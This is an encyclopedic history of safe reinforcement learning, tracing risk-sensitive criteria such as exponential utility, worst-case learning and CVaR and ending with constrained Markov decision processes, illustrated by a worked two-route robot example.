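# The history of safe reinforcement learning, from risk-sensitive control to deep learning benchmarks

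## Decision processes, feedback control and the meanings of safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn this way while avoiding harm. A widely used definition, from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* by García and Fernández (2015), covers learning to maximise average reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats that definition but calls the term "heavily overloaded".

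The word "safe" has several meanings largely because the ideas came from different fields. Operations researchers developed ways to make decisions under uncertainty and weigh the risks. Control engineers had methods for proving that a machine would stay within its operating range, and researchers in formal methods (the mathematical checking of programs against written requirements) had a logic for stating what must never happen. Machine learning added the concern that a system makes mistakes while it is learning.

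### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ next. The next state depends only on the current state and action. This is mainly a requirement on how the state is described. For example, if a robot's battery charge affects how far it gets, the charge has to be part of the state.

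A policy, written π, gives the action for each state, or the probabilities of the actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along that trajectory, usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps adds about 3.5 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Because transitions are random, the same policy yields different returns on different runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of these returns, called the expected return. García and Fernández use "return" for the average itself, which obscures the difference between the average and the returns of individual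 runs, a difference that risk-sensitive methods depend on.

A value function stores expected returns. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, so values at neighbouring states constrain each other. Dynamic programming, Bellman's method, solves the resulting equations but needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. After each step the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

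Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α is a step size. With an old estimate of 5, a reward of 1, a best next value of 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 10 and the new estimate is 5.5. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy.

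Trying every action can be dangerous. A common exploration method is the ε-greedy rule, in which the learner usually takes the action that seems best but, with small probability ε, takes a random one. Most exploration rules ignore risk, as García and Fernández point out. An ε-greedy learner is as likely to take a random action near a cliff edge as in the middle of a field.

### Feedback control, by way of a pendulum

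Control engineers describe the same loop in other words. The learner is a controller, its surroundings are the plant, and the controller usually minimises a cost where a reinforcement learner would maximise a reward. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write the dynamics, meaning the equations for how the system moves, as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

where x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance, an input that nobody controls, such as wind or the rain that fills a reservoir. Give w a probability distribution and the equation yields the transition probabilities of an MDP. The worst-case tradition in control gives it only bounds and asks what the most harmful w within them could do. In feedback control the controller measures the state again and again and computes each action from the latest measurement, so it can correct for a push that a fixed schedule of actions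 would ignore.

A pendulum with friction is enough to introduce the remaining ideas. It is also less of a toy than it looks, since, as Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics*, the dynamics of most multi-link robot arms are those of many coupled pendula. Let θ be the angle from hanging straight down, m the mass, l the length, g the acceleration due to gravity and b the friction. With dots for rates of change, the motion obeys

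ml²θ̈ + mgl sin θ = −bθ̇

No practical formula gives θ as a function of time. The energy is easier to follow. Measured so that it is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, it is

V = ½ml²θ̇² + mgl(1 − cos θ)

and its rate of change works out as θ̇(ml²θ̈ + mgl sin θ), which the equation of motion turns into −bθ̇². That is never positive, so the energy never rises. It stops falling only when the velocity is zero, and at the end of a swing that lasts an instant. The pendulum must therefore approach a point where it can stay still. If it starts with too little energy to go over the top, that point is straight down.

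V is an example of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere around it, and never increasing as the system runs. Such a function shows that the target is stable, meaning that the system stays as close to the target as one likes if it starts close enough. Asymptotic stability means that the system also converges to the target. A strictly decreasing V proves this directly; otherwise, the proof needs an extra argument like the one about the end of the swing. The method does not require solving the equations of motion, but it does require finding V, which is hard for a complicated machine.

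Value functions are closely related to Lyapunov functions. In optimal control, the value function gives the lowest achievable future cost. Along an optimal trajectory, it falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, so Tedrake observes that it can also serve as a Lyapunov function when the cost is never negative. Lyapunov analysis requires much less, since any function that decreases along the system's trajectories will do.

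An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the pendulum, the states at or below any given energy form such a set. If it is released from rest at 60 degrees, it never swings past 60 degrees, with or without friction, because it lacks the energy. Staying inside a chosen set doesn't guarantee returning to an equilibrium, or the reverse. Without friction, the pendulum stays within 60 degrees but never settles. A pendulum that is certain to settle may still knock over a glass standing at 30 degrees on its first swing.

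Uncertainty complicates both. Tedrake gives the example of a one-dimensional system, ẋ = −x + x³ + w, where w can be anywhere between −¼ and ¼. The system's resting point depends on w, but whenever x²/2 equals ⅓, it is decreasing for every allowed w, so the state cannot cross that boundary outwards. The smaller set where x²/2 is below 1/32 is not invariant, because a constant w can push the state out of it. Both conclusions depend on the bounds for w being correct.

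### What "safe" can mean

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions of safety, the first from a dictionary, while *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* sorts the literature into four aspects that do not match those definitions. This history distinguishes five recurring meanings of safety by what each requires of a policy.

Safe can mean that **the return has a low spread or a good tail**. Two policies with nearly the same average return can differ greatly in their bad runs. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy's expected return is 1 higher than another's, but its worst-case return is 266 lower. Wang and Chapman call a criterion "risk-neutral" if it uses only the average, and place risk-averse criteria between that and considering only the worst case. Under a risk-averse criterion, a city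 might judge its storm drains by the average overflow in the worst 1% of cases. Exponential utility, an early risk-averse criterion, weights bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. All these criteria apply to a single quantity, the return, so they account for harm only if the reward includes it.

One meaning of safe is that expected harm stays below a limit. The designer measures harm separately from reward, as a safety cost that counts collisions, falls or overdoses, and requires the expected total to stay under a threshold. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prevalent formalism of recent years. Because the limit applies to an average, a ceiling of 0.01 collisions per trip permits a collision on one trip in every hundred. Gu and colleagues also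 list a stricter version, which requires the total cost of a run to stay within its bound with at least a stated probability.

An agent can be called safe if it never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe, a definition that Gu and colleagues take from Hans and co-workers. Some engineering limits fit this definition. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can cause irreversible damage. Avoiding unsafe states takes foresight, because a car one metre from a wall at high speed has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Control engineers therefore look for an invariant set, a set of permitted states that the controller can always keep the system within. This requires a trustworthy model of the dynamics and bounded disturbances, and Wang and Chapman add that the resulting policy may be too cautious to use.

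**Returning to an equilibrium.** This is stability as it applies to a pendulum, and it suits machines that have a resting or operating point. A similar-sounding definition from Moldovan and Abbeel, also in Gu and colleagues' list, requires only that the agent be able to reach each state it visits from any other state it visits. Such an agent may wander indefinitely as long as its errors are reversible, whereas a stable controller returns to its equilibrium.

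**Satisfying a logical specification.** Temporal logic is a language for describing the order of events, which computer scientists proposed in the 1970s for verifying programs. In one of Wang and Chapman's examples, a system must always stay in a region and eventually reach a target inside it. A probabilistic version requires the first with probability at least 0.9 and the second with probability at least 0.8. "Never enter an unsafe state" is one of the simplest rules the language can express. Checking other rules, such as one that lets a system enter a region only after visiting another, requires some memory of the past. Shields, components that block or replace actions that violate such a specification, come from this tradition.

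Gu and colleagues also include a definition under which agents are safe if they "act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". This definition concerns whether the designer specified the right objective. Kushwaha and colleagues treat that question as complementary to safe reinforcement learning, and most of the work in this history assumes that the reward, the costs and the labels are correct.

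### During learning and after it

Any of these requirements can apply to the finished policy, to the learner's behaviour during training, or to both. García and Fernández's "and/or" admits all three cases, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues require constraints to hold during both training and deployment. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that reinforcement learning traditionally judged only the finished policy. That is reasonable when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computer time, but not when it takes place on a real helicopter.

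Safety throughout learning is much harder to achieve. *DOPE* (2021), a paper on exploration under constraints, formalizes it as a requirement that every policy the learner runs belong to the set of safe policies. But which policies are safe depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not yet know. No algorithm can meet the requirement without some further assumption, so the paper assumes that the learner starts with one policy known to be safe. Nearly every method that promises safety from the first step relies on some form of prior knowledge, whether a baseline policy, a teacher or a model with error bounds.

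A training record without accidents also does not show that the learned policy is safe. If a human supervisor steps in whenever the learner is about to fall, the learner may finish training without falling and still have a policy that makes it fall once the supervisor leaves.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The long route always gives a reward of 8. The short route gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95, but otherwise the robot falls, which gives a reward of 0 and a safety cost of 1. The short route's expected reward is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so a risk-neutral robot takes it. Later sections each apply their own criterion to this example so that the criteria can be compared.

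These figures assume that the robot already knows the probability of a fall, which a learning robot has to estimate from its own trips. After ten trips on the short route, it has about a 60% chance of not having fallen, and its estimate for the route would then be exactly 10. Fifty trips would teach it more about the risk, but it should expect two or three falls in that time, and the damage they cause.

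### A short chronology

The dates of the later works follow the citations in the surveys by García and Fernández and by Kushwaha and colleagues.

| Year | Development | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bellman introduces the Markov decision process | Optimal control and operations research |
| 1972 | Howard and Matheson bring exponential utility to decision processes | Operations research |
| 1970s | Computer scientists propose temporal logic for checking programs | Formal methods |
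| 1989 | Watkins introduces Q-learning | Machine learning |
| 1994 | Heger brings worst-case and other risk criteria to reinforcement learning | Machine learning |
| 1999 | Altman sets out the theory of constrained MDPs | Operations research and stochastic control |
| 2005 | Geibel and Wysotzki build the probability of reaching an error state into the objective | Machine learning |
| 2012 | Gillula and Tomlin demonstrate learning with safety guarantees on a flying quadrotor | Control engineering |
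| 2015 | García and Fernández publish their survey | Machine learning |
| 2017 | Achiam and colleagues publish constrained policy optimisation for deep networks | Machine learning |

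## Risk-sensitive objectives, from exponential utility to risk-averse learning

A risk-neutral robot takes the short route because its average reward of 9.5 is higher than the long route's guaranteed 8. An owner who wants to avoid the one trip in twenty that ends in a fall might prefer the long route, but maximising expected return cannot express that preference. Ronald Howard and James Matheson provided a way to express it in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They kept the ordinary MDP but ranked policies by their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a decision-maker would accept in exchange for the gamble.

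### Exponential utility

For a random return R, the certainty equivalent is

CE(R) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

with the natural logarithm and a risk parameter β above 0. The term exp(−βR) is a penalty that climbs steeply as the return falls, so a few bad runs can dominate the average penalty. The logarithm and the factor −1/β turn that average back into units of reward. A certain return of 8 has a certainty equivalent of 8 whatever β is.

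When β is small, the formula has a simple approximation. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(−βR)] ≈ 1 − βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²]

Since log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, the logarithm of this is −βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²), ignoring terms in β³ and beyond. The last bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/β leaves

CE(R) ≈ E[R] − (β/2) Var(R)

so a larger β charges more for spread. Letting β shrink to zero recovers the expected return.

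Sources disagree about which sign of the risk parameter means risk aversion. Wang and Chapman use a negative parameter. García and Fernández define positive β as risk-averse, but the formula that follows penalises variance only when β is negative. Below, positive β means risk-averse.

The short route's return has a variance of 10² × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75, which gives these values:

| β | Certainty equivalent of the short route | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
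|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.18 | 9.26 |
| 0.3 | 7.77 | 8.79 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 7.13 |
| 10 | 0.30 | −14.25 |

The long route is worth 8 at every β, so the robot takes the short route at β = 0.1 and the long one at β = 0.3, switching near β = 0.275. The approximation works well at β = 0.1 but would keep the robot on the short route until β reached about 0.63, because variance does not measure how lopsided the gamble is. At β = 10, the approximation puts the short route's value below the worst return the robot could get.

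The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles every reward, the robot switches at about 0.138 instead. This makes β hard to choose, and Wang and Chapman add that it can be interpreted only qualitatively, as a weight on the variance, and only where the approximation holds. In their earlier simulations, greater risk aversion sometimes raised both the mean and the variance of the cost.

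Exponential utility makes planning much easier because if every possible return rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. A robot with exponential utility therefore chooses the same route whether it has already earned 0 or 100 that day. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus (1996), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models*, explain that a decision-maker with constant risk aversion must have either a linear or an exponential utility. People's risk aversion often isn't constant. In the paper's example, a portfolio manager might hesitate more over risking half of a billion dollars than half of $10,000.

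Past rewards drop out because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so whatever the robot has already earned becomes a constant factor. Dynamic programming can therefore work with the current state alone. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the value at step t is

Vₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βVₜ₊₁(s′)) }

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The ordinary recursion has the expected value of the next state in place of the logarithmic term. Howard and Matheson used value iteration, which applies such a recursion repeatedly, for processes of finite duration. For endless ones they developed a policy iteration method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, later proved that the finite recursion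 works for continuous states and actions too, under conditions that include bounded costs. The leading earlier method had carried the running total of costs as an extra state variable, which their proof shows to be unnecessary for exponential utility.

### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Jacobson brought exponential utility into control engineering in 1973. He studied linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, and related cautious control of these systems to a deterministic game against an opponent.

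Suppose an adversary can replace the true probabilities P with others, Q, before the robot sets out. The adversary wants the robot's return to be low but must pay for the distortion. The price is KL(Q, P)/β, where KL(Q, P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of log(Q/P). The price is zero if the adversary changes nothing and increases as Q moves away from P. The certainty equivalent is exactly the result of the adversary's best choice:

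CE(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/β }

The proof is short. Let Q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability under P by exp(−βR) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Writing P in terms of Q* in the definition of the divergence gives, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + KL(Q, P)/β = CE(R) + KL(Q, Q*)/β

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, which leaves only the certainty equivalent.

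On the short route at β = 0.3, a fall keeps its weight of 0.05, while a successful trip's weight shrinks from 0.95 to 0.95 × e⁻³, or about 0.047. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a fall a probability of about 0.51. The expected return under the new probabilities is 4.86, and adding the adversary's penalty of 2.91 for changing them gives the table's value of 7.77. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same change is three times as large, and the adversary raises the probability of a fall only to about 0.13.

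Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, present Ben-Tal and Teboulle's more general form of this result, in which different risk criteria correspond to different ways of penalizing the distortion. García and Fernández credit Osogami, and Moldovan and Abbeel, with showing in 2012 that an MDP with exponential utility is equivalent to a robust MDP, where the policy must do well under the worst transition probabilities in some range. Engineers can therefore justify exponential utility as protection against errors in their model's probabilities, whatever their attitude to risk. The parameter β sets how much protection they want.

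That protection covers only events that are possible under P. The adversary can make them more likely, but it can't add an event to which P gives zero probability, because the penalty would be infinite. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an experiment on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The researchers trained agents with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them with other lengths. The risk-neutral agent did significantly worse when the length changed, which they offer as a reason for using risk-sensitive objectives. But if the simulated dynamics contain no noise, a longer pole produces movements that have zero probability under the original model. The formula then guarantees nothing, and only tests can show whether a risk-sensitive agent copes better.

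### From Jacobson to H-infinity control

In Jacobson's linear setting, the adversary can act by pushing the system. Suppose the controller's action would leave the system at position m, but noise w with mean zero and variance σ² moves it to m + w, at a cost of (m + w)². Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise by w has a divergence of w²/(2σ²), so the adversary pays w²/(2βσ²) for the shift. The largest net cost that a deliberate push can cause is

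max over w of { (m + w)² − w²/(2βσ²) } = m²/(1 − 2βσ²)

Computing the exponential criterion directly for the random noise gives the same term plus one that doesn't depend on m, so the random problem and the game lead to the same choice of m.

With σ² = 1 and β = 0.25, the adversary's best move is to push the system by a further m, which doubles the weight on m². If moving closer to zero takes fuel, the risk-averse controller will therefore burn more of it than a risk-neutral one. At β = 0.5, the penalty for pushing is too small to stop the adversary from making the cost as large as it likes. The exponential criterion is then infinite whatever the controller does, which limits how risk-averse such a controller can be.

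H-infinity control, a worst-case method, involves a similar trade-off. The engineer looks for a controller that keeps the total squared error below g² times the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance is. If an adversary chose the disturbance to maximise the total squared error minus g² times the total squared disturbance, it could never get a result above zero for a system that started at its target. In the one-step example, 1/(2βσ²) corresponds to g², so a larger β means a tighter guarantee. Glover and Doyle (1988) analysed how controllers that satisfy such a bound relate to the risk-sensitive linear controller over an infinite horizon. Their work connected a criterion from decision theory with one of the main tools of robust control.

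Chapman and Smith recount that Peter Whittle extended Jacobson's theory during the 1980s and 1990s, in particular to systems whose state the controller can't observe directly. Partial observation is harder to handle under exponential utility than in the risk-neutral case. A risk-neutral controller can summarise its past measurements as a probability for each possible state. Under exponential utility, the summary must also weight each possibility by the exponential of its accumulated cost, because that cost may differ between possible states and so no longer cancels as a common factor. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus credit James, Baras and Elliott with deriving the correct summary for general discrete-time problems, and point out that an earlier paper's claims of optimality were invalid because it had used the ordinary probabilities.

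### Learning from the worst case

Most of the work in control assumed a known model. When Matthias Heger took up risk in reinforcement learning in 1994, he proposed an algorithm that needs no model and judges actions by their worst outcomes. It changes Q-learning's update to

Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

The estimates start high and can only go down. The learner uses no step size because it keeps the worst result it has seen instead of averaging.

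The robot's estimate for the short route starts at 10 or above and stays there until the first fall. The estimate then drops to 0 and never rises again, so the robot takes the long route from then on. The worst-case criterion eventually produces a cautious policy, but the robot has to fall once to learn it.

A more serious weakness is that the method ignores how likely the worst case is. If the long route also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall, its worst-case value is 0 as well, and the robot has no reason to choose it over a route that is 50,000 times more dangerous. Chris Gaskett (2003) tested Heger's algorithm in a "cliff world" with random movements and, as García and Fernández report, found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. He proposed a compromise in which the update mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was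 about as pessimistic as Heger's but at least reached the goal in some cases.

Heger had also proposed a milder criterion in 1994, which ignores bad returns whose probability is below a chosen level. With that level at 1%, the robot would ignore the one-in-a-million chance of falling on the long route but not the 5% chance on the short one.

Exponential utility moves more gradually between the average and the worst case. As β grows, the term for the lowest return dominates the average penalty, and the certainty equivalent approaches that return. The short route's value has already fallen to 0.30 at β = 10. Coraluppi and Marcus (1999) examined this connection between risk-sensitive and worst-case control for finite-state MDPs. The connection made exponential utility attractive for learning because one parameter could cover the range from risk neutrality to extreme caution.

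### Why exponential utility fitted Q-learning badly

Q-learning moves its estimate a small step towards each new sample, so the estimate eventually approaches the mean. A certainty equivalent is the logarithm of a mean, which a learner can't get by averaging logarithms. If the robot applies the formula to a single return, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so a return of 10 gives 10 and a return of 0 gives 0. Averaging these results gives 9.5, the risk-neutral value, at every β.

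The learner could instead average the exponentials and take the logarithm afterwards. This works for a single trip, but the estimate then depends mostly on rare outcomes. At β = 1, a fall contributes 1 to the average and a successful trip contributes about 0.00005. A robot that has not yet fallen has no falls in its data, so it will value the short route at exactly 10 however risk-averse it is.

Another difficulty is that discounting can make the robot keep changing its plan. Suppose it makes the same choice every day, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.3, and wants the best certainty equivalent for its total discounted reward. A reward t days away counts for only 0.9ᵗ as much, so the gamble is smaller and the effective risk parameter is 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Today that is 0.3, which favours the long route. Tomorrow it is 0.27, just below the switching point, so the best plan is to take the long route today and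 the short route every day after that. But if the robot replans tomorrow with β = 0.3, it will put off the short route by another day, even though the routes haven't changed.

Ordinary Q-learning stores one value for each state and action, which is not enough for a policy that depends on the date. Jaquette had noticed this dependence in the 1970s. In 2026, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to handle it when the model is known and has finitely many states and actions. Their methods produce a policy that varies only during the first N periods and then stays fixed. The error can be as small as the user chooses, and N grows only with the logarithm of 1/error. At β = 3, the robot in the example would take the long route for 23 days and the short one from then on. Earlier methods treated the risk parameter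 as a continuous state variable and often gave no error bound. The new methods solve a practical planning problem, but they don't give a learner a way to estimate the same values from experience. The confusion over signs also persists in this paper, which labels a positive parameter risk-seeking, whereas Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus give the same formula for costs and correctly call it risk-averse.

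In *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002), Vivek Borkar adapted Q-learning to exponential utility for finite Markov chains and proved that the algorithm converges to the desired solution with probability one. The proof uses a differential equation that describes the average movement of the noisy estimates. In *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* (2008), Basu and co-workers extended the approach to values that are weighted sums of chosen features, so the learner no longer needs a separate entry for every state.

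Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier took a different approach in 2002, in a paper also called *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They considered the worst case too restrictive and saw no obvious model-free algorithm for exponential utility, so they left the return alone and changed how the learner responds to surprises. The surprise in Q-learning is the temporal difference, the gap between the new sample and the old estimate:

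δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Their learner multiplies δ by 1 − κ when it is positive and by 1 + κ when it is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives worse-than-expected outcomes more weight than better-than-expected ones. The rest of the update stays the same, and the algorithm converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

For the short route, the estimate q settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

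0.95 × (1 − κ) × (10 − q) = 0.05 × (1 + κ) × q

The estimate is 9.5 at κ = 0, about 8.64 at κ = 0.5, and 5 at κ = 0.9. The robot switches to the long route at κ ≈ 0.65. As κ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the worst case. The method therefore covers a similar range to exponential utility but needs only one ordinary value for each state and action.

Those values are harder to interpret because they are no longer expected returns, nor are they certainty equivalents under the exponential formula. García and Fernández object that distorting the values loses the true long-term worth of each action and may make a policy too pessimistic. A setting such as κ = 0.65 also does not translate directly into a probability of a fall.

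### Conditional value at risk

Finance produced a criterion that is easier to explain. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which took its modern form in the early 2000s, is the average result in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. If τ is that fraction, then for a return R

CVaR(R) = max over η of { η − (1/τ) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The best η is the threshold where the worst fraction begins, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define CVaR as a loss, with the opposite sign.)

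On the short route, the worst 5% of trips all end in a fall, so the CVaR is 0 at 5% or any smaller fraction. In the worst 10%, half end in a fall and half earn a reward of 10, so the CVaR is 5. In the worst 25%, a fifth end in a fall and the CVaR is 8, the same as the long route's. An owner who cares about a fraction smaller than 25% should therefore send the robot the long way.

CVaR also has an adversary, but this one can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ without penalty. At τ = 0.1, it raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.5, which again gives an expected return of 5.

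The drawback of CVaR is that it takes more computation to optimise. Whether a run belongs to the worst 10% depends on its total, so the best next action may depend on what has already happened. A robot that performed badly in the morning may need to act differently in the afternoon from one in the same place that performed well. Planning methods deal with this by adding a record of the past to the state, which makes the problem much larger. Wang and Chapman report simulations of a stormwater system in which optimising exponential utility took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores and optimising CVaR took 136 hours, though they had not written the code for speed.

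Data are also scarce when learning, because at τ = 0.05 only about one run in twenty falls within the tail. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández describe a method by Morimura and co-workers that learns the distribution of returns and then chooses actions by CVaR. At that time, the method had proved effective only in a simple MDP with 14 states. CVaR has since become popular for autonomous systems, which Wang and Chapman attribute to its intuitive meaning and sound mathematical properties. For example, if one policy never does worse than another, its CVaR is never worse either.

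### Low variance can hide danger

The mean minus a multiple of the variance lacks that property. Suppose there is a third route on which the robot always falls and earns 0. Its variance is zero, so its score is 0 at every β. The short route's score is 9.5 − 2.375β, which is negative once β exceeds 4. Above that value, a robot that uses this score will choose to fall on every trip rather than on one trip in twenty. The exact certainty equivalent never leads to this choice, because the short route's value stays above 0 for every β.

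Variance also counts unusually high returns as risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Compare it with a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 900. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 47,500, so a criterion based only on mean and variance ranks them equally. At β = 0.001, exponential utility values the lottery at about 32 and the gamble, with its possible large loss, at about 18. García and Fernández also cite a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) that optimising mean minus variance in an MDP is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method exists for it unless many other problems believed to be hard can also be solved efficiently.

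Exponential utility and CVaR avoid these mistakes, but they also depend only on the return. Suppose the robot earns 9 for delivering a parcel by a fourth route and then always falls down the steps on its way out. If the designer has assigned no penalty to the fall, the return is always 9. Exponential utility, CVaR and Heger's worst-case criterion all assign this route a value of 9 and rank it above the harmless one worth 8. Making the robot more risk-averse doesn't change this ranking, because the fourth route's return never varies.

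In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) therefore defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering an error state, rather than in terms of the return. Error states are those that are undesirable or dangerous to enter. By this definition, the fourth route has a risk of 1, the short route 0.05 and the long route 0. García and Fernández draw on this work when they object that a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk.

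The probability of an error is easy to fit into reinforcement learning. The learner records a cost of 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. If a run ends at its first error, the expected total of these costs equals that probability. The total must be undiscounted, as it was in an earlier version of the idea, Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001). With discounting at γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 50 steps would count as a risk of only about 0.005.

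Geibel and Wysotzki then looked for good policies whose risk stays below a threshold set by the user, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP. The learner still has to estimate the probability of an error, and García and Fernández point out that temporal-difference methods can do this only by visiting error states repeatedly. A robot learning this way would have to keep falling until its estimate was good enough.

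## Limits on expected cost and the constrained Markov decision process

Geibel and Wysotzki's threshold on the probability of an error was a use of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model that operations researchers had studied since the 1960s. With a CMDP, the owner of the two-route robot can set a limit, say 0.02 expected falls per trip, and look for the policy that earns the most reward within it, instead of having to express a dislike of falls through the reward or a risk parameter.

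### From inventories to communication networks

The CMDP grew out of linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. In the 1960 paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, Alan Manne used an inventory problem to show that a linear program could optimise a Markov decision process. Dynamic programming could already do that, and Manne claimed only that linear programming might be an efficient alternative.

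Linear programs could also handle large numbers of side constraints that would be difficult to treat by dynamic programming, as Derman and Klein (1965) pointed out in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*. A limit on total cost can be added to a linear program as one more constraint. Dynamic programming works out the best action one state at a time, which is difficult under such a limit because a risk taken in one state leaves less room for risk in the others.

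Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook carried the idea further. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, recalls that he and his adviser, Arie Hordijk, found his thesis subject in the book in 1976, and that additional constraints became one of his main topics. Control researchers were also using linear programming. Kushner and Kleinman (1970), in *Mathematical Programming and the Control of Markov Chains*, derived linear programs for the chains that result when an engineer divides continuous time and space into steps. In 1985, Frederick Beutler and Keith Ross found that, under a single limit on long-run average cost, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

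Eitan Altman gave the theory its standard form in the 1990s. His paper *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extended it to infinitely many states, and his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) collected the results. Derman and Klein's paper predates the book by 34 years, although Kushwaha and colleagues credit the book with introducing the CMDP.

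Much of the motivation for constrained Markov decision processes came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how a single network by then had to carry voice, video and data, each of which tolerates different delays and losses. Some networks offered contracts that guaranteed bounds on delay, loss and throughput as long as the customer's traffic stayed within agreed limits. An operator deciding which calls to admit therefore had to consider several quantities at once, with no obvious way to weigh lost packets against late ones.

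Early work on constrained Markov decision processes dealt with communication networks rather than harm to people or machines. A limit on average cost suits a network well because the probability of packet loss is itself an average over a great many packets. Safety researchers later adopted the same limit for events where the average matters less.

### The linear program

With a single cost c(s, a) and a limit d, the problem is to

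maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

over all policies. Neither expectation is a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, since changing the action in one state changes how often the system reaches the others. The remedy is to choose different variables. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the system is in state s and takes action a:

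x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over all times t. These numbers make up the occupation measure of the policy. Both expectations are now plain weighted sums, which gives the linear program

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The third line is the flow-balance equation. On the left is the discounted number of visits to s. A visit is either the start of the run or an arrival from some earlier state s′, and an arrival comes one step later, so it counts for γ times as much. Any set of non-negative numbers that balances in this way is the occupation measure of some policy.

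One can recover that policy from a solution by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) do in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If a state has no visits in the solution, any action will do there.

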